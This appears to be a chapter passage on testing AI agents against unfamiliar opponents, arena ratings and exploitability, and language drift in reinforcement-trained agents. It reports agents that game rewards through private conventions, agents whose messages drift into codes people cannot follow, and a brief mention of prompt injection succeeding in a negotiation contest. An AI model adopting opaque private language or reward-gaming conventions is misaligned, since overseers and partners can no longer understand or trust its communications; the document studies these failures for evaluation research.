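Testing the target against opponents it never faced in training takes fewer resources than training an exploiter. These may be other developers' agents, agents from separate runs of the same training method, or people. Such tests resemble the conditions an agent will face in use. However, the opponents have usually not adapted to the target, so an agent can do well against all of them and still have a serious weakness.

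### Cross-play and held-out populations

Cross-play is play between agents trained separately. The tester lists the agents down the side of a table and again along the top, then has every pair play. The diagonal cells hold self-play scores, and the rest hold cross-play scores.

Suppose agents A, B and C each learn by self-play to divide five books. Two players talk, and then each privately enters a number. The pair scores 10 if the numbers add up to five and 0 otherwise. A and B learn to enter the number of books they will receive themselves. C learns to enter the number the other player will receive, which works just as well with a copy of C.

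| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For n agents, the gap between self-play and cross-play is

gap = (1/n) Σ over i of u(i, i) − 1/(n(n−1)) × Σ over i ≠ j of u(i, j)

The gap here is 10 − 3.3 = 6.7. All three agents look perfect in self-play, and only the gap shows that their success depends on the partner sharing a private convention.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores is useless because it is always 0 when the players swap seats. Each agent averages 0 against its copy, and every win in one cell of the table is a loss in another. The tester has to read the table by rows. A row's average shows how the target does against a typical member of this group, and its lowest score gives a lower bound on exploitability, since every opponent in the table is legal. A best responder would make the target's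 score as low as possible, but the agents in the table were all built for other purposes.

An agent may also have learned replies to the particular opponents in the table. Testers guard against this with a held-out population, a set of opponents they keep out of the agent's training.

### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors programs

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues collected 43 programs from two competitions held around 2000 for *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A game lasts 1,000 throws, and each throw is worth 1, 0 or −1. Random play is safe but wins nothing on average, so most of the programs look for patterns in their opponent's throws, which may make their own throws predictable.

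The researchers scored each player in two ways. Its population return is its average score per game against a program drawn at random from the 43. Its within-population exploitability is the highest average amount that any of the 43 wins from it. The overall score is population return minus within-population exploitability.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Overall score |
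|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, a competition winner | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocainebot, a competition winner | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Chinchilla, 400 million parameters | 110.1 | 323.0 | −212.9 |
| Random play | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000 | −1,610.1 |

Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models from 2022, received the history of throws in rock-paper-scissors and predicted the opponent's next one. The software then played whatever would beat the prediction. Without any training on the game, the largest version scored higher than all but three of the 43 programs. Much of its return came from weak programs, such as one that always plays rock, and it lost by small margins to the strongest ones.

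By the standard definition, the model's exploitability is 1,000, about 22 times the 45.8 in the table. The model always makes the same throw after the same history, so an opponent with a copy of it could predict every throw and win all 1,000. One of the 43 programs takes its throws from the digits of pi. No other program won more than 81 per game from it, but an opponent who recognised the sequence would win every throw.

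Lanctot and colleagues checked their within-population measure of exploitability by training eight exploiters against each program and keeping the best result. These exploiters won 420.3 per game on average, compared with 316.1 for the within-population measure. The researchers decided that their measure, which takes less computation, was close enough, but the trained exploiters also give only a lower bound on exploitability. The within-population measure can also overestimate exploitability. In one set of tests, it gave a random player a score of 9.3, though the player's true exploitability is 0, probably because of selection bias.

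The researchers also trained a learning agent against 33 of the programs and tested it on the other 10, repeating this with 50 different splits. It won 120 to 130 per game from the unfamiliar programs. An agent that trained and played against all 43 won about 220, so a large part of its return depended on having trained against those opponents. The best agent in the study trained against all 43 programs and a copy of itself, and scored 247.0 overall. Its lead would probably shrink against new programs.

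### Unfamiliar partners in Concordia

When both sides can gain, an unfamiliar partner can lower an agent's score without trying to. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at NeurIPS 2024 that tested how agents cope with this. Concordia is a platform for text simulations in which a game master program decides what happens when the players act. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around the model, such as its prompts and memory. The contest therefore tested prompting and software design, and none of the agents were trained through self-play.

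The agents took part in five kinds of situation:

- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- reality-show contestants playing short games such as the prisoner's dilemma

Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, most players were copies of the submitted agent and a few were background players written by the organisers. The copies might then lose out to background players who let others do the work. In visitor mode the proportions were reversed, so the agent had to fit in with other players' customs.

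The teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then scored them on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with new background players and with changes to the time, place and number of participants. The best agents went on to play one another in a cross-play round. (Smith and colleagues give the number of finalists as five in some places and six in another.)

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline that the organisers call a rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions.

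Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents overfitted to the public scenarios. This is plausible, especially because the new scenarios were variations on the same five situations, but the evidence is informal and the final scenarios may have been harder.

These scores are also a poor measure of exploitability. An agent can score badly because it misses a deal that would have helped everyone, or because Gemma writes something irrelevant, as it sometimes did. The organisers included some uncooperative background players, but did not optimise any of them against a particular agent.

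### Deal or No Deal with people

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained agents by self-play and then tested them in games with people. In their game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, and then each privately submits a list of the items it will take. If the two lists don't exactly account for all the items, both players score 0.

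If X is the value of a player's own items and Y is the value of the other player's items, the player's reward is

R = X + λY

With λ = 0 the game is semi-competitive, because each player wants the better share but both need a deal. With λ = 1 it is fully cooperative, and with λ = −1 it is zero-sum.

The researchers started with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. In each of ten training rounds, the model played 500 games against a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it to imitate the dialogues with above-average rewards. They then paid 60 crowdworkers to play against versions from different rounds, which produced 1,175 dialogues.

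| Payoff | Opponent or partner | Average score | Games ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | Its own copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% |
| Semi-competitive | People | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Cooperative | Its own copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |

The gains carried over to people. This was not certain, because earlier research on cooperative games had found that agents trained by self-play often failed with other partners, as Liao and colleagues note. The gap is still large: after ten rounds, the cooperative model reached a deal in 91 percent of games with a copy of itself but only 64 percent with people. Some of the difference came from human mistakes, such as not reading long messages to the end.

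The cooperative score of 11.6 with people was also a peak, and scores fell before the tenth round. The best possible average in this version of the game is 15, so a model that reaches a deal in 64 percent of games can average at most about 9.6. By the end of training, its results with people had therefore probably fallen well below its self-play score.

A second experiment shows how self-play scores can hide such a decline. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on semi-competitive games played by GPT-4, a stronger model, and then applied self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the average score against people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, while the self-play score barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6. The drop could be partly noise, since the 1,175 dialogues were spread across many versions of the model.

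Most of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules and reach a deal. The untrained model often invented items or submitted lists that contradicted what it had just agreed. When Liao and colleagues looked only at semi-competitive games with people that ended in a deal, scores no longer rose with training (correlation −0.04), so the model had not learned to get better terms from people.

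### Overfitting under strict competition

In the zero-sum version, the model reached more and more deals with its copy, but it did not improve against GPT-4 in tests of 100 games per round. In preliminary tests with people, about 95 percent of games ended without a deal. The model had learned to submit the items that the other player should receive, as agent C did in the book example. The lists match when both players do this, but not when one of them plays normally.

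Liao and colleagues explain that few games in this version earned a positive reward, so the model had few examples to imitate, and some of those had succeeded through the inverted lists. They conclude that this kind of training needs a starting model that already succeeds fairly often by legitimate means.

The same model shows why cross-play can miss exploitability. A player who always claims every item cannot score below 0 in the zero-sum game, because the two lists match only if the other player claims nothing. Both players can do this, so the value of the game is 0. A game without a deal also scores 0, so in a cross-play table, a model that never reaches a deal with strangers would look as safe as an equilibrium player.

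But an opponent who knew about the habit could offer the model every item. The model would then submit an empty list, since the other player was supposed to get nothing, and the opponent would claim everything. The lists would match, and the model would lose up to the maximum of 10 points. The reported tests did not include this exploit.

### Training against fixed models

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem with scarce rewards in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They trained open models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players have secret roles. One player learned while fixed language models played the others. When the only reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at about 0.38.

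The researchers then rewarded intermediate steps, such as correctly identifying the werewolves or getting other players to vote as intended. They also trained one model to play every member of the villagers' side. In nine-player Werewolf, the villagers' win rate against the fixed opponents rose from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent.

Nine other models played the werewolves for 100 games each to test whether this success depended on the training opponents. The villagers' win rate ranged from 72 percent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 percent against Qwen3-4B. This is good evidence that the skill transfers to other language models, but weaker evidence of robustness, because none of the nine could adapt to the villagers.

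The villagers are also copies of one model and may recognise each other by habits of speech that an adaptive werewolf could imitate. The silent crewmates in *Among Us* used a similar trick, which worked only until the imposter adjusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success against language models doesn't show that an agent would succeed against people.

No people played in this study, but people rated transcripts of the games. The trained villagers averaged 2.52 out of 5 overall, compared with 1.43 for the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues write that invited people gave all 178 ratings, but they also describe a check for overlap between "the evaluator model family" and one of the opponents, which suggests that a language model gave some of them. Parts of the study are unfinished, including one training curve, for a DeepSeek model learning Avalon, which the researchers describe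 as a placeholder until a stable run is complete.

### People as exploiters

Human testers can find weaknesses that automated methods miss, because people aren't limited to moves that a model already makes or suggests. A person can lose one strange game, guess why the target behaved that way, and use the next game to test that guess. The Go expert who beat KataGo also beat a second program with the same attack, and people in the negotiation competition discovered that prompt injection worked.

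A person's average winnings in fresh games give a lower bound on exploitability, but failed attempts are much less informative. If ten people try to exploit the agent and none succeeds, up to about a quarter of similar people could still be able to, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 60 people, that limit falls to about 5 percent, but a single person who succeeds could still publish the method for others to use.

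*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) compared language models with only ten people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. The models had no training on the game. In one test the opponent changed its strategy partway through, for example from cooperating to defecting. Reaction speed matters for exploitability because an opponent who builds trust and then defects earns 5 per round instead of 3 until the player stops cooperating.

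In the published table, the best model needed 3.7 rounds to recover from the change and people needed 5.4, but the introduction states that the models adapted more slowly than people. The payoffs are also hard to reconcile with the rules. Against an opponent that never changed strategy, the model supposedly cooperated 81.4 percent of the time and earned 4.25 per round. Even if the opponent always cooperated, a model cooperating at that rate could earn at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 per round. Until Singh and colleagues explain these figures, the comparison with people is very weak evidence either way.

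Incentives matter as much as sample size. In the 2017 study that introduced Deal or No Deal, people earned $0.10 per game, plus $0.05 for a perfect score. Liao and colleagues found that this scheme encouraged people to finish games as quickly as possible, so they paid $0.20 per point in the semi-competitive version. That rewards good bargaining but still discourages experiments. A worker who usually scores five points and spends ten games on tricks that end without a deal gives up $10, when average pay for the whole task was $37.50. With a limit of 40 games, the worker would have to earn an extra 1.7 points in each of the remaining 30 to make up the loss.

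A tester who wants people to act as exploiters could keep the target frozen, let the same people play it for many games, and pay them for the best exploit they find instead of for every point they score. Sharing transcripts between players would also help, since one player may easily perfect a trick that another noticed by accident.

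## Why arena ratings understate exploitability

Most public comparisons of language agents come from arenas, where many agents play one another and the organisers turn the results into ratings. Arenas provide unfamiliar opponents, which self-play lacks, on a scale few single studies can match. But a high rating is little evidence about an agent's worst case, because it depends on how often the agent wins overall and hardly at all on which opponents beat it.

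### From wins and losses to a rating

The Elo system, which began in chess, gives each player a number R. The difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

Players with equal ratings should each win half their games, and a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Turned round, the formula gives the rating gap for a player who wins a share p of its games:

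R_i − R_j = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Arenas often fit all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the same predictions. In the version that Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe, the software looks for the ratings that maximise

Σ over players of W_i × log γ_i − Σ over pairs of N_ij × log(γ_i + γ_j)

Here γ_i = 10^(R_i/400), W_i is player i's total number of wins (a draw counts as half), and N_ij is the number of games between i and j. The formula contains each player's total wins but not the results of individual pairings. Suppose one player beats each of ten opponents 60 percent of the time. Another always loses to one of the ten and beats each of the others two thirds of the time. If every pair plays equally often, the two players get the same rating.

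### One exploiter among ten opponents

Suppose an agent wins 75 percent of its games against each of nine ordinary opponents. Its rating is 400 × log₁₀(3) = 191 points above theirs. Then an exploiter that always beats the agent joins the pool. The table treats all the agent's opponents as equally rated:

| Opponents | Agent's average win rate | Agent's rating lead | Agent's worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
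| 9 ordinary | 75% | 191 | 75% |
| 9 ordinary, 1 exploiter | 67.5% | 127 | 0% |
| 37 ordinary, 1 exploiter | 73% | 173 | 0% |

The agent's exploitability is 1 in both of the last two rows, which is the maximum if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The rating changes less when the pool is larger.

The exploiter can be a poor player in general. If it wins 10 percent of its games against the nine ordinary opponents, it ranks last of the eleven players. A full Bradley–Terry fit then puts the agent 109 points above the ordinary opponents and the exploiter 243 points below them. According to these ratings, the agent should beat the exploiter 88 percent of the time, but it never does. The exploiter that beat KataGo while losing to amateurs would rank similarly on a leaderboard.

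An average over games can hide a weakness in the same way. Plomecka and colleagues rated 39 commercial models on ten games, from chess to bargaining, using 147,015 matches played up to November 2026. They combined the results into one rating that weighted every game equally. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first, 68 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it should win about 60 percent of their games. But in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game about enclosing squares, Carbon came last. Claude Fable 5.2 was 907 points ahead, so Carbon should win less than 1 percent of the time. An opponent who could choose the game would therefore beat the top-rated model almost every time by using Claude Fable 5.2 to play Dots and Boxes, without training anything.

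### Pools without an exploiter

Most arenas have no opponent built to beat a particular agent. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, where commercial models play with default settings and no extra training. In chess, each pair played 40 games. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, ten models played 20,000 hands per pair, or 900,000 in total. The software dealt each set of cards twice with seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck.

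The poker results give a lower bound on exploitability for the losing models, because at least one opponent must have won as much from a model as the pool did on average. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with the 75 it would have lost by folding every hand, so its exploitability is at least 0.949 big blinds per hand.

The winner, GPT-5.2, gained 46.6 per 100 hands and won more than half its matches against every opponent, so its results give no lower bound on its exploitability. This is weak evidence that it is hard to exploit, because the poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested also did well in competition, and local best response won at least 318 per 100 hands from each of them. For comparison, the best and worst results in *Game Arena* differ by about 141 per 100 hands.

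The opponents in this arena adapted to some extent. Their prompt told them to start from equilibrium play and depart from it when they noticed a weakness, and they could read every earlier hand in a 100-hand session, with both players' cards revealed. This makes the test harder than a match against a fixed program, but the opponents kept no memory between sessions. The exploiter that Piche and colleagues trained against GPT-OSS-120B needed about 3,200 games before it began to profit.

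The average also does not show upsets in individual pairings. GPT-5 mini, in last place, won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Grok 4 came third in chips but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its total came from large wins in a few pairings, such as against GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90 percent of their matches.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a NeurIPS 2025 competition that attracted 944 agents from 76 teams. The agents played 29,571 games of Colonel Blotto, a three-player prisoner's dilemma with messages, the word-clue game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf. The organisers rated the agents with TrueSkill, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. In an open first stage, teams could keep revising their agents. For the final, the organisers froze the agents, reset the ratings, and set a minimum number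 of games per agent, which was 50 for Secret Mafia and 30 for each of the others.

A team that revises its agent to climb such a ladder adapts it to the whole pool, so it has little reason to look for a trick that beats only one opponent. The ladder also measured things other than strategy. In Secret Mafia, a few agents made so many invalid moves that the rankings partly depended on surviving other players' errors. An outside pool is still a better check than self-play. One entrant found that self-play training had made its agent worse, a decline that games against the agent's own copies could easily have hidden.

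### Circular results

Elo ratings rank all players on a single scale, so they can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose a pool has three rock-paper-scissors players, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even chance in every pairing, although every result is certain. An exploiter creates such a cycle because it beats the agent, the agent beats the ordinary opponents, and those opponents beat the exploiter.

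Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for circles in 31,472 games of eight-player Werewolf among eight models. For each pair of models, they counted how often one was on the winning side while the other lost. The full results contained no circles. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two circles each, compared with 0.047 in samples of the full size, so most apparent circles in small studies of this kind are probably noise. This is good evidence that unmodified models form a clear order in Werewolf, but none of the eight was an exploiter.

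The way an arena schedules its matches can make an exploiter harder to notice. Plomecka and colleagues save money by playing fewer matches between two models once the fitted ratings make it clear which is stronger, which cut the number of matches by 61.7 percent. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 95.6 percent of the maximum number of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5 percent, or about six matches where the maximum is 40. An exploiter near the bottom of the ratings might therefore win all six of its matches against the top agent, and the software would probably schedule no more, because confidence in which agent is stronger depends on both agents' results against everyone else.

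### Near-copies in the pool

An agent's average also depends on which opponents have entered, even if the agent plays the same way. In the example with nine ordinary opponents and one exploiter, adding nine near-copies of the ordinary opponents raises the agent's lead over the average opponent from 127 to 156 points. Adding nine copies of the exploiter instead cuts the agent's average win rate to 35.5 percent and puts it 104 points behind.

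Real pools contain many related models. The 39 models in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* come from four companies, and 14 of them are from OpenAI. Plomecka and colleagues did not measure how alike these models play, but they showed that ratings move when the pool changes. As the pool grew from 23 to 39 models, GPT-5.5's rating fell by 27 points relative to the average of 15 unchanged models, including GPT-5.5 itself. Their order was much more stable, with only 2 of the 105 pairs changing places.

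### Prompts and game software

An arena rating measures a model together with its prompt and the software that shows it the game and reads its moves. Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models after updating this software, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been last of 23, gained 95 points. Among all 23 models, 34 of 253 pairs changed order. The retested models played new games against a changed pool, so the software may not explain the whole change, but the ratings of models that weren't retested changed much less.

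*MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes to a prompt can reverse the ranking of models, and that results vary a great deal between repeated runs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played five text games against three other models. With a plain prompt it won 25.1 percent of the time, and the typical variation between runs was 44.9 percent of the average.

The researchers then improved the prompt through self-play, playing 2,000 matches of each of the five games. They kept the prompts that won most reliably and had the model write down lessons from finished games, which it could read in later ones. The win rate rose to 49.5 percent and the variation fell to 6.4 percent, with no change to the model's weights.

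An arena's pool fixes the prompts of the agent's opponents, which can hide how exploitable the agent is. In Wang and colleagues' ultimatum game, GPT-OSS-120B bargained well against an opponent with a plain prompt and badly against one with an optimized prompt. An arena that included only the plain version would have missed this weakness.

### Changing how arenas score agents

In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which treats the table of results as a zero-sum game in which each side picks a player from the pool. Each player's rating is its average payoff against the game's equilibrium mixture of players. Without the exploiter, the agent in the example is the best choice against everyone, so it rates 0 and the ordinary opponents rate −0.5. With the exploiter, the equilibrium mixture is 35 percent agent, 43 percent ordinary opponents and 22 percent exploiter, and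 every player rates 0.

The agent therefore loses its whole lead, and adding more copies of the exploiter changes nothing. This solves the problems with copies and circular results. But if nobody enters the exploiter, the agent keeps its lead, and even if somebody does, the tie at 0 doesn't show that the agent loses every game to it.

Siqi Liu and colleagues developed a related method in *Reevaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues apply to Werewolf. It adds a third player, who chooses the role on which to compare two models. With v as a model's win rate in a role, the payoffs are

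payoff to A = v(A, role) − v(B, role)

payoff to B = v(B, role) − v(A, role)

payoff to the role player = the size of the difference, whichever way it goes

If two models both win 70 percent of their games as villagers, but one wins 60 percent as a werewolf and the other 50, the role player does best by choosing the werewolf role. A solver then finds a correlated equilibrium, which assigns a probability to each combination of role and models so that no player gains by departing from the choice it is given. The solver picks the most spread-out equilibrium so that one noisy role doesn't determine the ratings. A model's rating is its average margin across opponents and roles, weighted by those probabilities.

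This helps expose a model that is weak in one role, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did badly as the seer. However, each v is an average over all the recorded games in a role, so consistent losses to one rare opponent would barely lower it. The new ratings put the eight models in the same order as Elo.

A simpler change is to publish each agent's win rate in its worst pairing beside its rating, since the arena already has the results. In the example, 0 percent would appear next to the 127-point lead. But picking the worst of many pairings introduces selection bias. If an agent had a 50 percent chance of winning each game and played 40 games against each of 38 opponents, its lowest win rate would on average be about 33 percent. Replaying the worst pairing would correct this bias, but the result would still cover only opponents in the pool.

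Arenas could also train or search for an exploiter against each leading agent and publish its winnings. Of these changes, only this one involves searching for new opponents. The score depends on how much training or search goes into the exploiter, so the organisers would have to use about the same amount for every agent. *MINDGAMES* provides a possible starting point, a frozen set of top-ranked agents that anyone can play against offline. But developers can also train against a public set, which makes a high score against it weaker evidence of skill.

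### The case for ratings

Ratings measure performance against typical opponents, which is what a developer needs to know for many uses. An agent that schedules meetings with other companies' assistants will mostly meet ordinary models that haven't studied it. The rankings are also fairly robust. Plomecka and colleagues removed each of the ten games in turn, and the same four models stayed in the top four every time.

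Arenas also have a cost advantage, because the same games rate every model in the pool. In bargaining, rating 39 models cost $15,892 in fees, or about $400 per model. Piche and colleagues paid roughly $300 in fees to train an exploiter against GPT-5 Nano, and used 56 hours on one chip. The games and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an arena's operators could afford to train exploiters against at least its leading agents in short games. Poker is much more expensive. Rating 28 models over 100-hand matches cost about $1.04 million, and training an exploiter against an expensive model could take thousands of such matches.

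## Language drift and staying close to human play

An arena opponent or a human tester can probe an agent only if the two understand each other. Reinforcement learning can make that harder because it rewards the result of a conversation regardless of the wording. Researchers call it language drift when an agent's messages gradually depart from ordinary human language or meaning during training. Developers usually counter drift with a penalty that keeps the agent close to an anchor policy, a model of human play. The penalty reduces drift, but it is much less certain that it makes an agent harder to exploit.

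### Drift in form, in meaning and in use

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) trains pairs of agents, a speaker and a listener, on a picture game. Both agents see the same two cartoon scenes. The speaker describes one, and both earn a reward if the listener picks it. The speaker starts as a captioning model that writes ordinary English, and training on this reward can change its language in three ways.

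Drift in form is a loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker described a scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word.

Drift in meaning changes what words refer to. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, had one agent translate French into English and another translate that English into German. In one case, the first agent came to write "punk" in 15 of the 35 test sentences that called for "child". The second agent had learned the new meaning, so it could still write "kind", the German for "child".

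Drift in use is harder to notice because each sentence is fluent and true, but the partners privately give it extra meaning. In the picture game, a speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the listener picked the right one. The pair may have come to use the sentence for a hat of a particular colour. In a negotiation, an agent might agree to a deal in plain English and then carry out a different trade.

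Drift in how an agent uses language can make it directly exploitable. The inverted lists did this to GPT-3.5 in the zero-sum version of Deal or No Deal.

### How researchers found and countered drift

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained some of the first negotiating agents that learned directly from dialogue. They trained a small network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. When they updated both negotiators, the agents' language diverged from human language, so they froze one as the imitation model and gave the other an ordinary imitation update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

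Some drift remained. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human messages, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that this could also reflect different decisions about what to say. Results with people were mixed:

| Agent | Score against the frozen imitation model | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
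| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With reinforcement learning and simulated look-ahead | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Averaged over all games with people, both reinforcement-learned agents in the paper's table scored slightly less than the imitation agent, because more of their negotiations failed. The paper reports that its reinforcement-learned agents outperformed the imitation agent, which is true if one counts only games that ended in a deal or compares each agent's score with its partner's.

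Lee and colleagues chose translation because they could check the intermediate English against a correct version. They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The first agent's reward was the probability that the second agent assigned to the correct German sentence. In some runs, they added a bonus for English that was probable under a separate language model. In others, they also added a bonus when an image-matching model could match the English sentence to the photograph it described.

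| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| English agent frozen, German agent trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, no bonus | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Bonus for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Bonuses for probable English and for matching the photograph | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without a bonus, the agents' German improved while their English score fell by more than half. With both bonuses, they kept most of their English and produced the best German, so staying close to human language did not hurt their performance on the task. The bonus for probable English can't preserve meaning alone, because a grammatical sentence about democracy would earn it even if the message should be about elephants. The photographs provided a check on meaning, but most conversations have nothing similar to check against.

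Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used a method that needs no outside check during training:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for a short time.
3. Have the teacher produce a set of example messages.
4. Train the student to imitate those examples, but only briefly.
5. Repeat with the improved student.

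The idea comes from research on how human languages pass between generations. Learners who see only a limited sample of a language pick up its regular parts more easily than its oddities, so brief imitation should filter out private codes. In the translation game, this method raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level, while ordinary training raised the German by 11.3 points and lowered the English by 10.2. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing in imitation of human data, much as Lewis and colleagues had. With a small share of imitation, the English drifted. A large share prevented this, but the German score was up to 3.6 points lower than with the new method.

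When the cycle stopped partway through and ordinary training continued, the English score began to fall sharply, so the method suppresses drift only while it runs. Rare words still caused errors under every method.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested their speakers with people, collecting 400 judgments for each. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the harder pairs of pictures:

| Speaker | With its training partner | With people |
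|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77 | 78 |
| Reward only, no English to start with | 98 | 50 |
| Captioning model trained on reward | 82 | 62 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the captioning model | 79 | 69 |
| Frozen captioning model, with reward used only to choose among its captions | 83 | 86 |

The speaker that invented its own code did best with its partner but no better than chance with people. The penalty recovered 7 of the 16 points of accuracy with people that the captioning model had lost in reward training. With 400 judgments per speaker, that gain is only about twice its standard error. Training the penalised speaker with a frozen listener raised its accuracy with people to 75 percent.

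Remedies that look only at the text can all miss drift in how agents use language. Lazaridou and colleagues made the speaker choose among captions that people had written, so its sentences were always fluent and true. They then trained more and more of the two agents' networks on the reward. Success with the partner rose from 88 to 96 percent, while success with people fell from 92 to 88 percent. The drift was entirely in how the agents used the captions, so a penalty on unusual wording would not have detected it.

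### Drift in recent language models

These early agents were tiny by current standards, and today's language models start with much better English. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measured whether today's models still drift. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, either by imitating written solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final answer, with five runs per model and method. Reasoning that had drifted should be harder to follow, so they cut each piece of reasoning off at various points and asked other models to guess the final answer from the fragment alone.

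After reinforcement learning, the reasoning of the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow than after imitation, even when the two versions solved about the same number of problems. Qwen showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller attribute this contrast to how much each model had to learn. Before training, Qwen already answered about 61 percent of the problems correctly, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop writing after answering. Llama and Gemma had answered fewer than a tenth correctly and had to find new ways to solve problems. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and one dataset.

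The Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions. Models trained separately with reinforcement learning understood one another's reasoning less well than models that had imitated the same solutions. If the same happens with messages in games, two agents from separate self-play runs could misunderstand each other for reasons unrelated to strategy, which would lower their cross-play scores. But the experiment was on reasoning, which opponents in a game normally don't see.

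*SCARCE* (2026) studied language models negotiating with each other in a coding system and found that the phrasing of their private reasoning barely changed over repeated rounds. The share of new vocabulary fell from about 50 to 12 percent. This is evidence that wording stays stable during play, but it doesn't show whether wording drifts during training.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, expect extended self-play to pull even a large language model away from human language. They did not test this, because their agents learn by planting and repairing software bugs. They argue that many languages would serve in any given game, and that a specialised one is often more efficient than English. They compare such a language to the acronyms of closed engineering teams, which outsiders can't follow. They recommend keeping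 human language in the training loop and not relying on self-play for language skills.

### The penalty for leaving human play

The usual way to keep human play in the loop is to subtract a cost from the payoff. In a given situation, q(a) is the average payoff of move a, ρ(a) is the probability that the anchor policy gives it, and π(a) is the agent's own probability. The agent maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − λ × KL(π, ρ), where KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a))

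The KL divergence is zero when the agent plays exactly like the anchor and grows as the agent moves away from it. λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. The anchor plays the same role as the magnet in magnetic mirror descent, but it is a human model instead of an even mixture.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't raise the total, so q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) must be the same for every move. Solving for π(a) gives

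π(a) = ρ(a) × exp(q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each move's probability is therefore its human probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its payoff.

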